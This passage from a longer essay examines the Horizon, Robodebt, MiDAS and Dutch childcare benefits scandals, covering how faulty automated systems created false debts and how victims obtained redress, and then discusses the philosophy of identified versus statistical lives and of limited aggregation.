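Faulty software makes the first step unusually hard, because the victim knows that she has lost money but not that the debt is false. A shopkeeper whose till is £500 short may suspect her own arithmetic, a dishonest assistant or the software, and she can seldom tell from one case which is at fault. If hundreds of tills come up short after the same installation, the software becomes the most likely explanation, but only someone who can see all the cases will notice the pattern.

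### Horizon's missing money

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in about September 1999. The Post Office held postmasters, who run branches under contract, liable for any shortfall. But some of the shortfalls Horizon showed did not exist. In 2015, a postmistress serving the Scottish town of Dalmellington entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Her screen froze, and each time she pressed the key again, Horizon recorded another delivery. After four entries it showed £32,000 received, so £24,000 seemed to be missing.

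The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that the system could produce false figures. Postmasters started complaining almost at once. Senior Post Office staff knew or should have known about the errors, but the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000. Thousands of other postmasters used their own money to cover shortfalls shown by the system.

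Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Yorkshire, rang the helpline 91 times about shortfalls at his branch. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he represented himself because he couldn't afford a lawyer. He lost in 2007, and the judge's order to pay £321,000 in costs bankrupted him.

Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the magazine published the first seven postmasters' stories in May 2009. Later that year, postmasters led by Alan Bates formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. The turning point came in 2019, when about 555 claimants won two High Court judgments, although the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money fighting their claims.

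### Robodebt's averaging error

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It compared the annual income recorded by the tax office with the earnings people had reported each fortnight while claiming. If the two did not match and the person didn't supply payslips, the welfare department divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

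Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, at A$2,000 each, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13. While on benefit she correctly reports earning nothing. Averaging gives

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight,

so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed. If the benefit is A$550 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she seems to have received A$450 too much each time. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, when she owes nothing. Averaging also understates what she earned in work, but she claimed no benefit then, so the two errors do not cancel.

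Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert, told a later royal commission that income averaging suited only people with stable earnings. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he points out that students were particularly exposed because the academic and tax years don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he had warned about the error in 2017 and thought at the time that officials "can't possibly have done that".

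Lawyers in the social services department doubted the legality of averaging as early as 2014, before the robodebt scheme began. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,300 each.

Two test cases run by Victoria Legal Aid ended the Robodebt scheme. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, brought the first in February 2019. The government cancelled her debt and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. The second concerned Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. The government returned her money, but her lawyers continued the case, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was invalid.

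### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a $47 million system called MiDAS, which began deciding fraud cases without human review in October 2013. When an employer reported wages for a whole quarter, MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks, including weeks when the worker had no job. It then sent questions to the person's online account and treated a failure to answer as evidence of fraud. People who had gone back to work had little reason to check an old benefits account, and the accusations could concern claims from as far back as 2007. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

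InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that, by the state's count, 93% of the fraud findings made without human review were wrong. The state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false and had not finished checking.

Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making automatic findings that August. The case ended in February 2017 with an agreement whose terms, described in State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017), show some of what had gone wrong. The agency promised to send its fraud decisions by post as well as email, to make sure it could match wages to particular weeks, and to delay collecting money while people appealed.

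### All-or-nothing repayments in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials' reading of the law was more to blame than a computer. Parents paid a nursery or childminder and received a benefit that covered part of the cost. If they could not prove they had paid all of their own share, the tax authority reclaimed the entire benefit. A family that had received €10,000 but could document only €1,400 of its €1,500 share would have to repay the full €10,000.

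From 2013 the authority used a model to help decide which families to examine. It gave applicants a risk score based partly on whether they had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection regulator later ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

In 2014 the tax authority stopped payments to about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began contesting the decisions. One of the tax authority's legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote in March 2017 that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate the parents. That August, the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 of the families. The authority still resisted until two journalists, Pieter Klein and Jan Kleinnijenhuis, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, forced it to release more information. The junior finance minister apologised to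 the Eindhoven families in June 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the next month.

### Why thousands of cases looked like isolated ones

Unlike the agencies, victims could not compare cases. Many postmasters testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. This made it harder for them to blame the software, and a postmaster in one village could not know about a similar shortfall in another.

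Australia's tribunal system had the same effect, although nobody had to lie. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many first-level tribunal decisions had rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department accepted its losses rather than appeal to a level that did. People who won were freed from their own debts, but others who later received letters did not know about those decisions.

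All four agencies also made the accused prove that the debt was false. The Post Office treated an unexplained shortfall as the postmaster's responsibility, and English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. Robodebt covered benefits going back to 2010–11, so people had to find payslips from employers who might have closed. This burden was heaviest for people who had moved often or held many short jobs, and their irregular earnings also made the averaging error larger.

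The agency usually held the evidence that could have cleared the victims. Fujitsu kept detailed transaction records and a log of known errors that postmasters could not see. Its engineers could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office long denied. Dutch parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out.

Shame kept many people quiet. Postmasters are often well known locally. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting because prosecutors offered to drop a theft charge in return, and their criminal records then seemed to confirm the Post Office's account. Felstiner and colleagues describe how such silence can end. A woman in Chicago said on television that she had won damages after a police strip search during a routine traffic stop, and hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories.

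But speaking out could also be dangerous, as anyone thinking of doing so could see from what happened to Andie Fox. When she criticised Robodebt in a newspaper in 2017, the department gave details of her case to another journalist, who published them. The royal commission found that the minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients to discourage criticism.

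A clerk who read a shortfall off a screen, or a judge who saw one postmaster and one set of accounts, may simply have trusted the computer. But managers in Britain and lawyers in Australia and the Netherlands had specific reasons to doubt their systems. They also had reasons not to act on that doubt, since admitting one error would have called into question past convictions or money already counted as savings in the budget.

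### From first warning to admission

The table measures the delay from two starting points: the earliest known warning to the agency or its supplier, even if that warning became public much later, and the first substantial public exposure. An admission means that the agency or a minister publicly accepted that the system had wronged at least some of the people affected.

| Case | First known warning | Public exposure | Official admission | From warning | From exposure |
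|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | By September 1999 | May 2009 | December 2019 | 20 years | 10½ years |
| Robodebt | Late 2014 | End of 2016 | November 2019 | 5 years | 3 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014 | August 2017 | June 2019 | 5 years | Just under 2 years |
| MiDAS | By April 2015 | April 2015 | By February 2017 | Just under 2 years | Just under 2 years |

These dates involve some judgement. Michigan's gap is short partly because the table starts from the lawsuit, though people had been disputing the agency's findings before then. The Dutch apology covered only the Eindhoven families, and thousands of others had to wait another year or more. The Post Office's apology of December 2019 was also limited, and came with a settlement of the High Court case.

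Horizon's victims took longest to be recognised, although some were imprisoned, a far more serious loss than most of those caused by Robodebt. One possible reason is that Robodebt reached hundreds of thousands of people within a few years, so lawyers and journalists soon met many of them, whereas the Post Office prosecuted about 1,000 people over more than a decade. Another possible reason is that anyone with a calculator could check Robodebt's income averaging, while nobody outside Fujitsu could easily examine Horizon's code.

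### Publicity and court rulings compared

Publicity was not enough to win redress for Robodebt's victims. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept it for almost three more years, while a website called #NotMyDebt collected hundreds of people's stories. The prospect of a binding court decision changed this in 2019. In September the government's most senior legal adviser told it that averaging could not justify the debts, and it announced the end of the practice eight days before the final order in Amato's case. In May 2020, facing a class action, it promised refunds.

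Redress in Michigan also followed the courts. Critics of the state's unemployment agency had been in the news for seven years by July 2022, when the state's supreme court ruled for the claimants in a second lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. Shortly afterwards, legislators provided $20 million to settle the suit, according to SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022).

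In the Dutch case, by contrast, the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. It reversed its position in October 2019, after the Ombudsman's report, the newspaper and television investigations and the minister's apology. The head of its judicial division later expressed regret that the change had taken so long. Parents had been bringing claims and losing them, so better access to the courts would not have helped much. Publicity, and members of parliament who kept asking for documents, probably mattered more.

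Horizon is the hardest to classify because ITV's drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, broadcast in January 2024, had such a visible effect. Newspapers had covered the scandal for 15 years, but the series made a small number of victims familiar to millions in one week. Lawyers reported about 50 new inquiries from possible victims within days, a response much like the calls to the television station in Chicago.

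The process of redress had already begun by then, however. The High Court ruled in the claimants' favour in 2019, and courts began overturning convictions in 2020. The government set up the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry in September 2020 and gave it legal powers in June 2021, according to the inquiry's timeline.

Sources disagree about when the police investigation began. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* says that police set it up in May 2024, after the drama, while Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) dates it to 2020. The first article also quotes the government as saying that its funding for the operation began in 2023, so the drama probably led to a larger national investigation rather than a new one.

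The drama's effect on the pace of redress is easier to see. By January 2024, courts had overturned about 93 convictions in just over three years. At that rate, another 600 would have taken about 20 years. Ministers promised legislation within days of the broadcast, and in May Parliament passed a law that quashed convictions as a group. The law quashed 611 convictions, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). Parliament is normally very reluctant to overrule criminal courts, and it had not done so in the four years since the High Court judgments.

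Compensation also grew. In July 2023, City AM's *Post Office scandal* reported offers of more than £120 million to about 2,500 postmasters. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reported that over 14,000 people had received about £1,731 million by 30 September 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the first covers offers under the Post Office's own arrangements and the second covers payments under all the Horizon schemes. Some of the increase would have happened anyway. In September 2023, ministers had announced £600,000 payments for people with overturned convictions, and the inquiry was already pressing them to move faster.

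The order of events suggests that the drama worked because the courts had already settled who was right. In 2009 the Post Office could answer seven named postmasters by insisting that its system was sound, but by 2024 it no longer could, and viewers angry about Bates and his colleagues were asking for something the government had already promised. Because the other three scandals had no similar drama, it is impossible to say how much of the change came from seeing individual victims, how much from the size of the audience, and how much from the general election due that year.

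### Who had received compensation by the end of 2026

The 555 High Court claimants settled for £57.75 million in 2019, but most of the money went to legal costs and to the companies that had financed the case. The claimants were left with about £12 million, or roughly £21,000 each. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes the later compensation schemes as slow and adversarial, and blames both the Post Office and its lawyers. In July 2025, the inquiry recommended a permanent public body to run compensation schemes for people wronged by the state, so that organisations would no longer assess claims against themselves.

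By September 2026, the schemes had settled 87% of the Horizon claims they had received. The inquiry's final report was once planned for 2025 but had not appeared by the end of November 2026. UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case* relays a BBC report that it should come out early in 2027. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that detectives had interviewed 12 of their 15 main suspects under caution. The detectives hope to give prosecutors their files by early 2028, more than 28 years after the first branches received Horizon.

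The Australian government agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In 2023 the royal commission published findings about what officials had known. These findings gave the victims' lawyers grounds to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Dutch government offered each affected parent at least €30,000. It had expected about 26,000 claims, but nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 it had accepted more than 40,000 of the claims.

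Michigan compensated the smallest share. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the agency initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, but Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) puts the number in the $20 million class action at about 3,000. Many others had recovered wrongly collected money after the earlier agreement, but they got nothing for evictions, bankruptcies or years of worry. The state supreme court had held that people had to give notice of a claim within six months of losing their money, so anyone who took longer to realise that the accusation was a computer error missed the deadline. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* adds that the state planned to spend $78 million replacing MiDAS, nearly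 four times the settlement.

A time limit like Michigan's excludes victims at the step that Felstiner and colleagues thought might matter most. They also warned that easier access to courts can mainly benefit people who have already recognised an injury and found someone to blame. Compensation schemes have the same weakness if victims must apply. The Justice Gap reported that 174 people in Britain had not answered letters asking about convictions that the government might be able to quash. A lawyer for claimants suggested that many were too frightened or distrustful to reply. The inquiry also found that the Post Office had held some claimants liable for only tens or hundreds of pounds. Other postmasters who paid such small sums may have blamed themselves, forgotten the payments and never applied.

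## Whether a known person has a stronger moral claim than a statistical one

Much of the philosophical debate over whether officials should put a known victim ahead of unknown ones is about whether a person who might die has a weaker complaint than one who certainly will.

### The case for equal treatment

The ten or so people the factory's pollutant kills are all particular people, and each loses as much as the trapped miner would. If the factory owner learned their names, the victims would have no more at stake than before.

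In 2009, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler applied this reasoning to AIDS. Antiretroviral drugs save patients already known to doctors, but spending the same money on prevention may save more people, though nobody can identify them. Johann Frick, who disagrees with Brock and Wikler, summarises their position in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* as the view that all human lives have equal worth, so there is no sound moral basis for giving identified lives any priority, other things being equal.

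There may not always be a particular person behind a statistical death. If a donor keeps her £50, there may be no fact about who would have lived if she had given it. In *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012), the philosopher Caspar Hare asks whether she can take consolation in the thought that nobody is worse off because she didn't give. That seems little consolation if one more person dies as a result.

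### Complaints about prospects

The best-developed case for giving a known person priority comes from contractualism, the theory associated with T. M. Scanlon. It holds that an act is right only if it can be justified to every person, meaning that no one could reasonably reject the principle behind it. People must object on their own behalf and cannot pool their objections. On this view, we should save Ann's life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache, because no one's headache gives them a complaint as strong as hers.

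Contractualists disagree about what counts as a complaint when the outcome is uncertain. On the *ex post* view, people complain about how they fare in the end. On the *ex ante* view, they can complain only about the prospects they faced when someone made the decision, so

strength of complaint = size of the loss × probability of suffering it.

Someone certain to die therefore has a complaint a million times as strong as that of someone with a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If a million people each face that small risk, one of them will die on average, but contractualists do not add these complaints together. So the certain victim has priority even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

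Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines, which have different faults. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, adds illustrative well-being figures of 10 for a life in full health, 8 for a life with one paralysed leg and 0 for death.

| Vaccine | Effect | Expected deaths | Each child's prospects |
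|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Saves everyone but paralyses one of each child's legs | 0 | 8 |
| Lottery | Gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 | 9.99 |
| Selective | Fully protects 999,000 children but fails for 1,000 known children with a particular genotype | 1,000 | 10, or 0 for the known children |

On the ex ante view, the lottery vaccine ranks first. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose it over the paralysing vaccine, since 9.99 is more than 8, and every other child's guardian would do the same. Whatever happens, the government can tell each family that it did what was best for their child on the information it had.

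The selective vaccine ranks last, although it kills no more children than the lottery vaccine. Compared with the lottery, each of the 1,000 known children loses 9.99 units of expected well-being, and each of the others gains just 0.01. The selective vaccine also ranks below the paralysing vaccine, because the known children would lose 8 units each and the others would gain only 2. Frick notes that we know someone will die under either the lottery or the selective vaccine, but we know who only under the selective one.

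An ex post contractualist prefers the paralysing vaccine to both of the others. The chance that the lottery vaccine would kill nobody is about 1 in 10<sup>434</sup>, so somebody will almost certainly have a complaint about losing his life. Choosing the paralysing vaccine would paralyse a million children to prevent about 1,000 deaths. Many people would find that choice hard to accept, since on Rüger's figures it gives up nearly two million units of well-being in total.

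Frick adds a case about miners because the vaccine example does not involve a conflict between one person's interests and those of others. Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. The ex ante view favours Jones, since no other miner can complain of losing more than a two-percentage-point improvement in his chance of survival.

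If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, but the individual complaints would be no stronger. Frick thinks the ex ante view goes too far here, and he would let other moral principles, such as concern for the total loss of life, override it. Rüger replies that an ex post contractualist could make the same exception, and that a theory doesn't explain much if it needs another principle whenever its verdict looks wrong.

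### When the victim's name comes to light

Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante verdict can change when the decision-maker learns who will be harmed. Suppose doctors have tested every child for the genotype, but a computer failure destroys the results. They still know that the selective vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 children. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9% chance of full health, so the vaccine becomes as acceptable as the lottery, but it would become unacceptable again if the doctors recovered the results.

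He presses the point with a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25. Their thicker glass will stop the bullets but leave the occupants permanently disfigured, at a well-being of 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Each then expects

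25/26 × 10 = 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and

1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52 if he shoots at the others.

On the ex ante view, he may therefore kill someone to save 25 people from a fairly minor injury. With 20 hostages, the figures would be 9.50 and 9.525, and he should spare the person in the ordinary box. Rüger argues that if the number of minor injuries matters in this way, the view allows the aggregation that contractualists wanted to avoid.

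A defender can reply that new information often changes what we should do, just as a doctor who discovers a patient's allergy should change the prescription. But the doctor has learned that the drug will do harm, whereas officials who learn Zeta's name learn nothing new about how many people will be hurt or how badly. Frick allows officials to act without a test that would cost too much, but that doesn't explain why the name should matter so much once they know it.

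Anna Mahtani raises a deeper problem in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, we should choose a policy if it gives everyone better prospects, but a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. Suppose Ann happens to be in the ordinary box. Under the name "Ann" she has a 1 in 26 chance of dying if the villain shoots at it, but under the description "the person in the ordinary box" she is certain to die. Mahtani favours a reading on which a policy must give better prospects under every relevant description, and shooting at the ordinary box would fail that test. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (Bovens 2024) responds to the later version of this challenge in Mahtani's book *Objects of Credence*.

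Measuring risk by the facts instead of by what anyone knows would also stop the verdict from flipping. Bastian Steuwer defends this view in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. Children with the fatal genotype would then have the same complaint whether or not the database worked. But many apparent risks may depend on facts nobody has discovered. If a child's biology already settles whether the lottery vaccine will work for her, the vaccine is actually selective, though nobody knows which children it will work for. Rüger doubts that objective physical chances exist and thinks a moral theory shouldn't depend on them.

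Economists face a version of the same problem. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2007) shows that information about who faces the greater risk does not change total expected well-being, but it can change the total amount people would pay for protection, which is the figure regulators use.

### Deciding as one would with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against relying on prospects. In their example, two boys will go blind unless a stranger treats them. One medicine leaves both with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other gives one boy full sight and leaves the other severely impaired, at 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to get either result. The second medicine gives each boy an expected value of (1 + 0.65) ÷ 2 = 0.825, which is higher than 0.8,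 so the ex ante view recommends it.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which boy would do badly under the gamble, she should choose the equal medicine for his sake. She doesn't know, but she can work out that she would choose it whether the unlucky boy were Adam or Bill. They conclude that she should choose it even without knowing. The boys' guardians might both prefer the gamble, but only because neither knows whether the boy in his care would be the unlucky one.

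The argument depends on giving extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. Someone who cares only about the total would choose the unequal medicine even with full information, because 1.65 is more than 1.6. Likewise, the argument counts against the lottery vaccine only for someone who would choose the paralysing vaccine after seeing a list of the children who would otherwise die.

The principle also applies only when full information would always favour the same choice. Suppose Teresa can save either one known person or exactly one unknown person in a crowd of a million. With full information, she would always be choosing between one death and another, so if only well-being matters, she should be indifferent. This supports treating the two equally. But if a million people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk, there is a 37% chance that none would die and a 26% chance that at least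 two would. Full information might then favour either side, so the principle gives no answer.

Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, takes the opposite view of the gamble. He argues that we should do what is in everyone's expected interests, because it is permissible to act in one person's expected interests, and acting for a group can consist of many such acts. One doctor may permissibly give Ann the lottery vaccine, and another may give it to Bob. If each of a million injections is permissible, it is hard to see how the whole programme could be wrong.

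Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument suggests an answer, because someone planning for the group knows that some people will do very badly so that others can do better, which nobody can tell from a single case. But if that makes the programme wrong, the same injections might be permissible when a million doctors decide separately and wrong when one minister decides for everyone. This counts against the ex post view. Hare's argument doesn't support rescuing Jones, though, because rescuing him is not in the other miners' interests.

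### The trouble with ordinary risks

More broadly, the ex post view seems to prohibit everyday activities. Over enough years, delivery vans will kill somebody, and that person's complaint will be far stronger than anyone's complaint about a late parcel. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many contractualist principles are really forms of aggregation, and that the others would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risks.

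Rüger answers that an ex post contractualist can take account of the probability that somebody will suffer a serious harm. In Frick's example with 100 miners, the chance that leaving the mine unsafe will kill at least two of them is only about 60%, so an ex post contractualist need not abandon Jones. This helps with small groups, but across a whole country's roads the probability that someone will die is practically 1, so Fried's objection applies again.

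Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two views by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. This would also help with Richard Endörfer's objection in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the ex ante view can't explain why we owe compensation to the eventual victims of a reasonable risk. On the ex ante view, a child can complain only about her prospects, so if those were good, she has no complaint when the vaccine fails. The combined view avoids this problem, but it still needs an account of how much weight each kind of complaint carries.

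### Fair risks, special relationships and the symbolism of rescue

Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, define the effect as a greater inclination to help people "identified as those at high risk of great harm". This definition combines being known with being in great danger. The volume includes Frick's chapter on AIDS and one by Michael Otsuka, whom Rüger cites among those who doubt that identification matters morally. Three other common defences of priority need separate treatment because they don't all favour the same people.

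One argument for favoring the known person is that risk should be distributed fairly. Jones faces near-certain death while his colleagues face a 3% risk, so rescuing him makes their chances more equal. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that this could matter, since someone who had a fair chance and lost may have been treated less unfairly than someone who never had one. But fairness has to be weighed against the number of lives saved. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes a conflict between saving the people most at risk and saving the greater number, and concludes that the ex ante view captures many, but perhaps not all, of our intuitions about it. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, accepts that reasonable people can disagree on the question.

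Another defence appeals to special relationships. Macklin and Cowan (2012), in *Given Resource Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*, argue against moving scarce HIV drugs from treatment to prevention. One reason to agree is that a doctor has taken on duties to her current patients that she doesn't have to people who may become infected next year. A health minister, however, is responsible for both groups. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve draw a similar distinction for breast cancer screening. A doctor advising one woman should consider her expected interests, but public officials must also consider the women who will end up worst off.

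The remaining defence is that rescue has symbolic value. A society that digs out a trapped miner shows its members that it won't abandon them, which is part of the appeal of the rule of rescue. This reassurance is a real benefit, but providing it may mean that other people die. A government that left 100 miners in a dangerous pit would also show how little it valued them, though fewer people might notice.

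### A trapped miner whom nobody can name

To separate a known name from a concentrated risk, suppose Jones is trapped behind one rockfall and one of his 100 colleagues is trapped behind another, but nobody knows which colleague. Both men will die without help, and there is only one rescue crew. The table compares this choice with Frick's original one.

| Defence of priority | Jones or 100 miners at small risk | Jones or one unnamed trapped miner |
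|---|---|---|
| Ex ante complaints, judged by what rescuers know | Jones | Jones |
| Ex ante complaints, judged by objective risk | Jones | Equal claims |
| Fair distribution of risk | Jones, unless too many others would die | Equal claims, if risk is objective |
| Special relationship | Whoever the rescuers have a duty to | Whoever the rescuers have a duty to |
| Symbolic value of rescue | Probably Jones | Jones, if the public responds to his name |

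Most of these defences can justify favouring Jones when his risk is much greater than anyone else's, but few give any weight to his name. The ex ante view that relies on what rescuers know gives it weight only because each of the 100 colleagues seems to have a 1% chance of being the unidentified trapped man. A roll call at the surface would identify that man and remove Jones's advantage without changing the danger to either of them. The symbolic defence would favour whichever man the newspapers had written about.

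None of these arguments clearly justifies giving more when the family had already been chosen, as donors did in Small and Loewenstein's Habitat experiment. As far as the donors knew, each of the four families was equally likely to get the house in both versions of the letter.

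## Whether many small losses can outweigh a few large ones

Contractualists would rescue the trapped miner because they compare his complaint with the other miners' complaints one at a time and never add the smaller ones together. People disagree about whether contractualists are right not to add them, even when everyone knows exactly who will lose what.

T. M. Scanlon's best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), involves no uncertainty. A worker is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, under equipment that has crushed his hand and is giving him very painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by cutting the broadcast for 15 minutes. Millions of people are watching a World Cup match with an hour left to play, and his injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free him at once, however many people are watching.

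Full aggregation adds up everyone's losses. Suppose that missing 15 minutes of football is a hundred-thousandth as bad as the worker's hour of agony. Then 100,000 viewers would together lose as much as he would, and five million would lose 50 times as much, so on this view he should wait.

Anti-aggregationists compare people one at a time and favour whoever would lose most. No viewer would lose nearly as much as the worker, so the rescuers should free him. But the same reasoning implies that we should save one person from death rather than a billion from paralysis. Tomlin (2017) calls this implication implausible in *On Limited Aggregation*.

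Limited aggregation allows smaller claims to be added together only if they are serious enough compared with the largest competing claim. Scanlon defended a version of this view and called such claims "relevant". On this view, enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death, but no amount of missed football can outweigh the worker's agony.

Limited aggregation fits many people's first reactions. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) reports a survey that asked 532 people whether any number of paraplegia cases, or of mild headaches, could outweigh a young adult's life. About 64% said yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, 31% said no to both, and 4% said yes to both. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

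### Voorhoeve's test of relevance

Voorhoeve had set out a precise version of limited aggregation in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). It has five steps.

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if nobody can satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
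5. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

The fourth step needs a threshold, and Voorhoeve derives it from what people may do for themselves. A weaker claim is relevant if the person who has it, caring about herself as much as morality allows, may help herself rather than a stranger with the stronger claim. A man who can afford either to prevent his own paraplegia or to cure a stranger's fatal illness may choose himself, though spending the money on the stranger would be admirable. He may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. In *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve argues that a person may also save her own arm rather than a stranger's life.

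The table applies the test to three groups. The strengths are invented for illustration.

| Claims | Strength of each | Total | May a person put this claim ahead of a stranger's life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 lost limbs | 100 | 100,000 | Yes |
| A billion headaches | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | No |

If only one group can get help, the three positions give these answers.

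| Choice | Full aggregation | Anti-aggregation | Voorhoeve's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death or 1,000 lost limbs | Limbs | Life | Limbs |
| One death or a billion headaches | Headaches | Life | Life |
| 1,000 lost limbs or a billion headaches | Headaches | Limbs | Limbs |

The last row assumes that nobody may avoid a headache by letting a stranger lose a limb. The reason for ignoring the headaches is that each of the billion sufferers, thinking only of herself and the dying person, would have to agree that the life comes first, so there is no conflict to settle by counting people. People about to lose a limb need not agree, and Voorhoeve decides between them and the dying person by counting how many are on each side.

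The case for the threshold depends on a view about how much people must sacrifice for others. Someone who thinks we must give up a limb to save a stranger would reach a position much closer to anti-aggregation by the same test. Frances Kamm, another defender of limited aggregation, accepts that a person may save herself from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, but she denies that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death. Voorhoeve finds her conclusion absurd.

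A threshold also makes the answer depend on how many people share a loss. The costly drug in the earlier NHS example gave one patient two years of healthy life and took 16 from others. If 16 people each lost a year, their claims would probably be relevant and would outweigh hers. If 1,600 people each lost less than four days, the total loss would be the same, but their claims would count for nothing because they could hardly put those days ahead of a stranger's two years.

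### Headaches and faster driving

Alastair Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends full aggregation, including its least appealing implication, that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent some finite number of mild headaches. He argues that most people already accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year, and the drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. If readers decide that it is, he replies that the same argument supports a limit of 40, or 30, or a ban on private cars.

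Norcross considers eight possible differences between the two cases and rejects them all. The first is that nobody can tell which crash victims would have lived under a lower limit, and there may be no fact about it. He answers with a story about two condemned prisoners in separate cells. The president decides to spare one, using a truly random device that will shut off the poison gas to one cell. The vice-president unplugs the device just before it does so, and both prisoners die. There is no fact about which of them would have lived, but unplugging the device seems as bad as killing one person.

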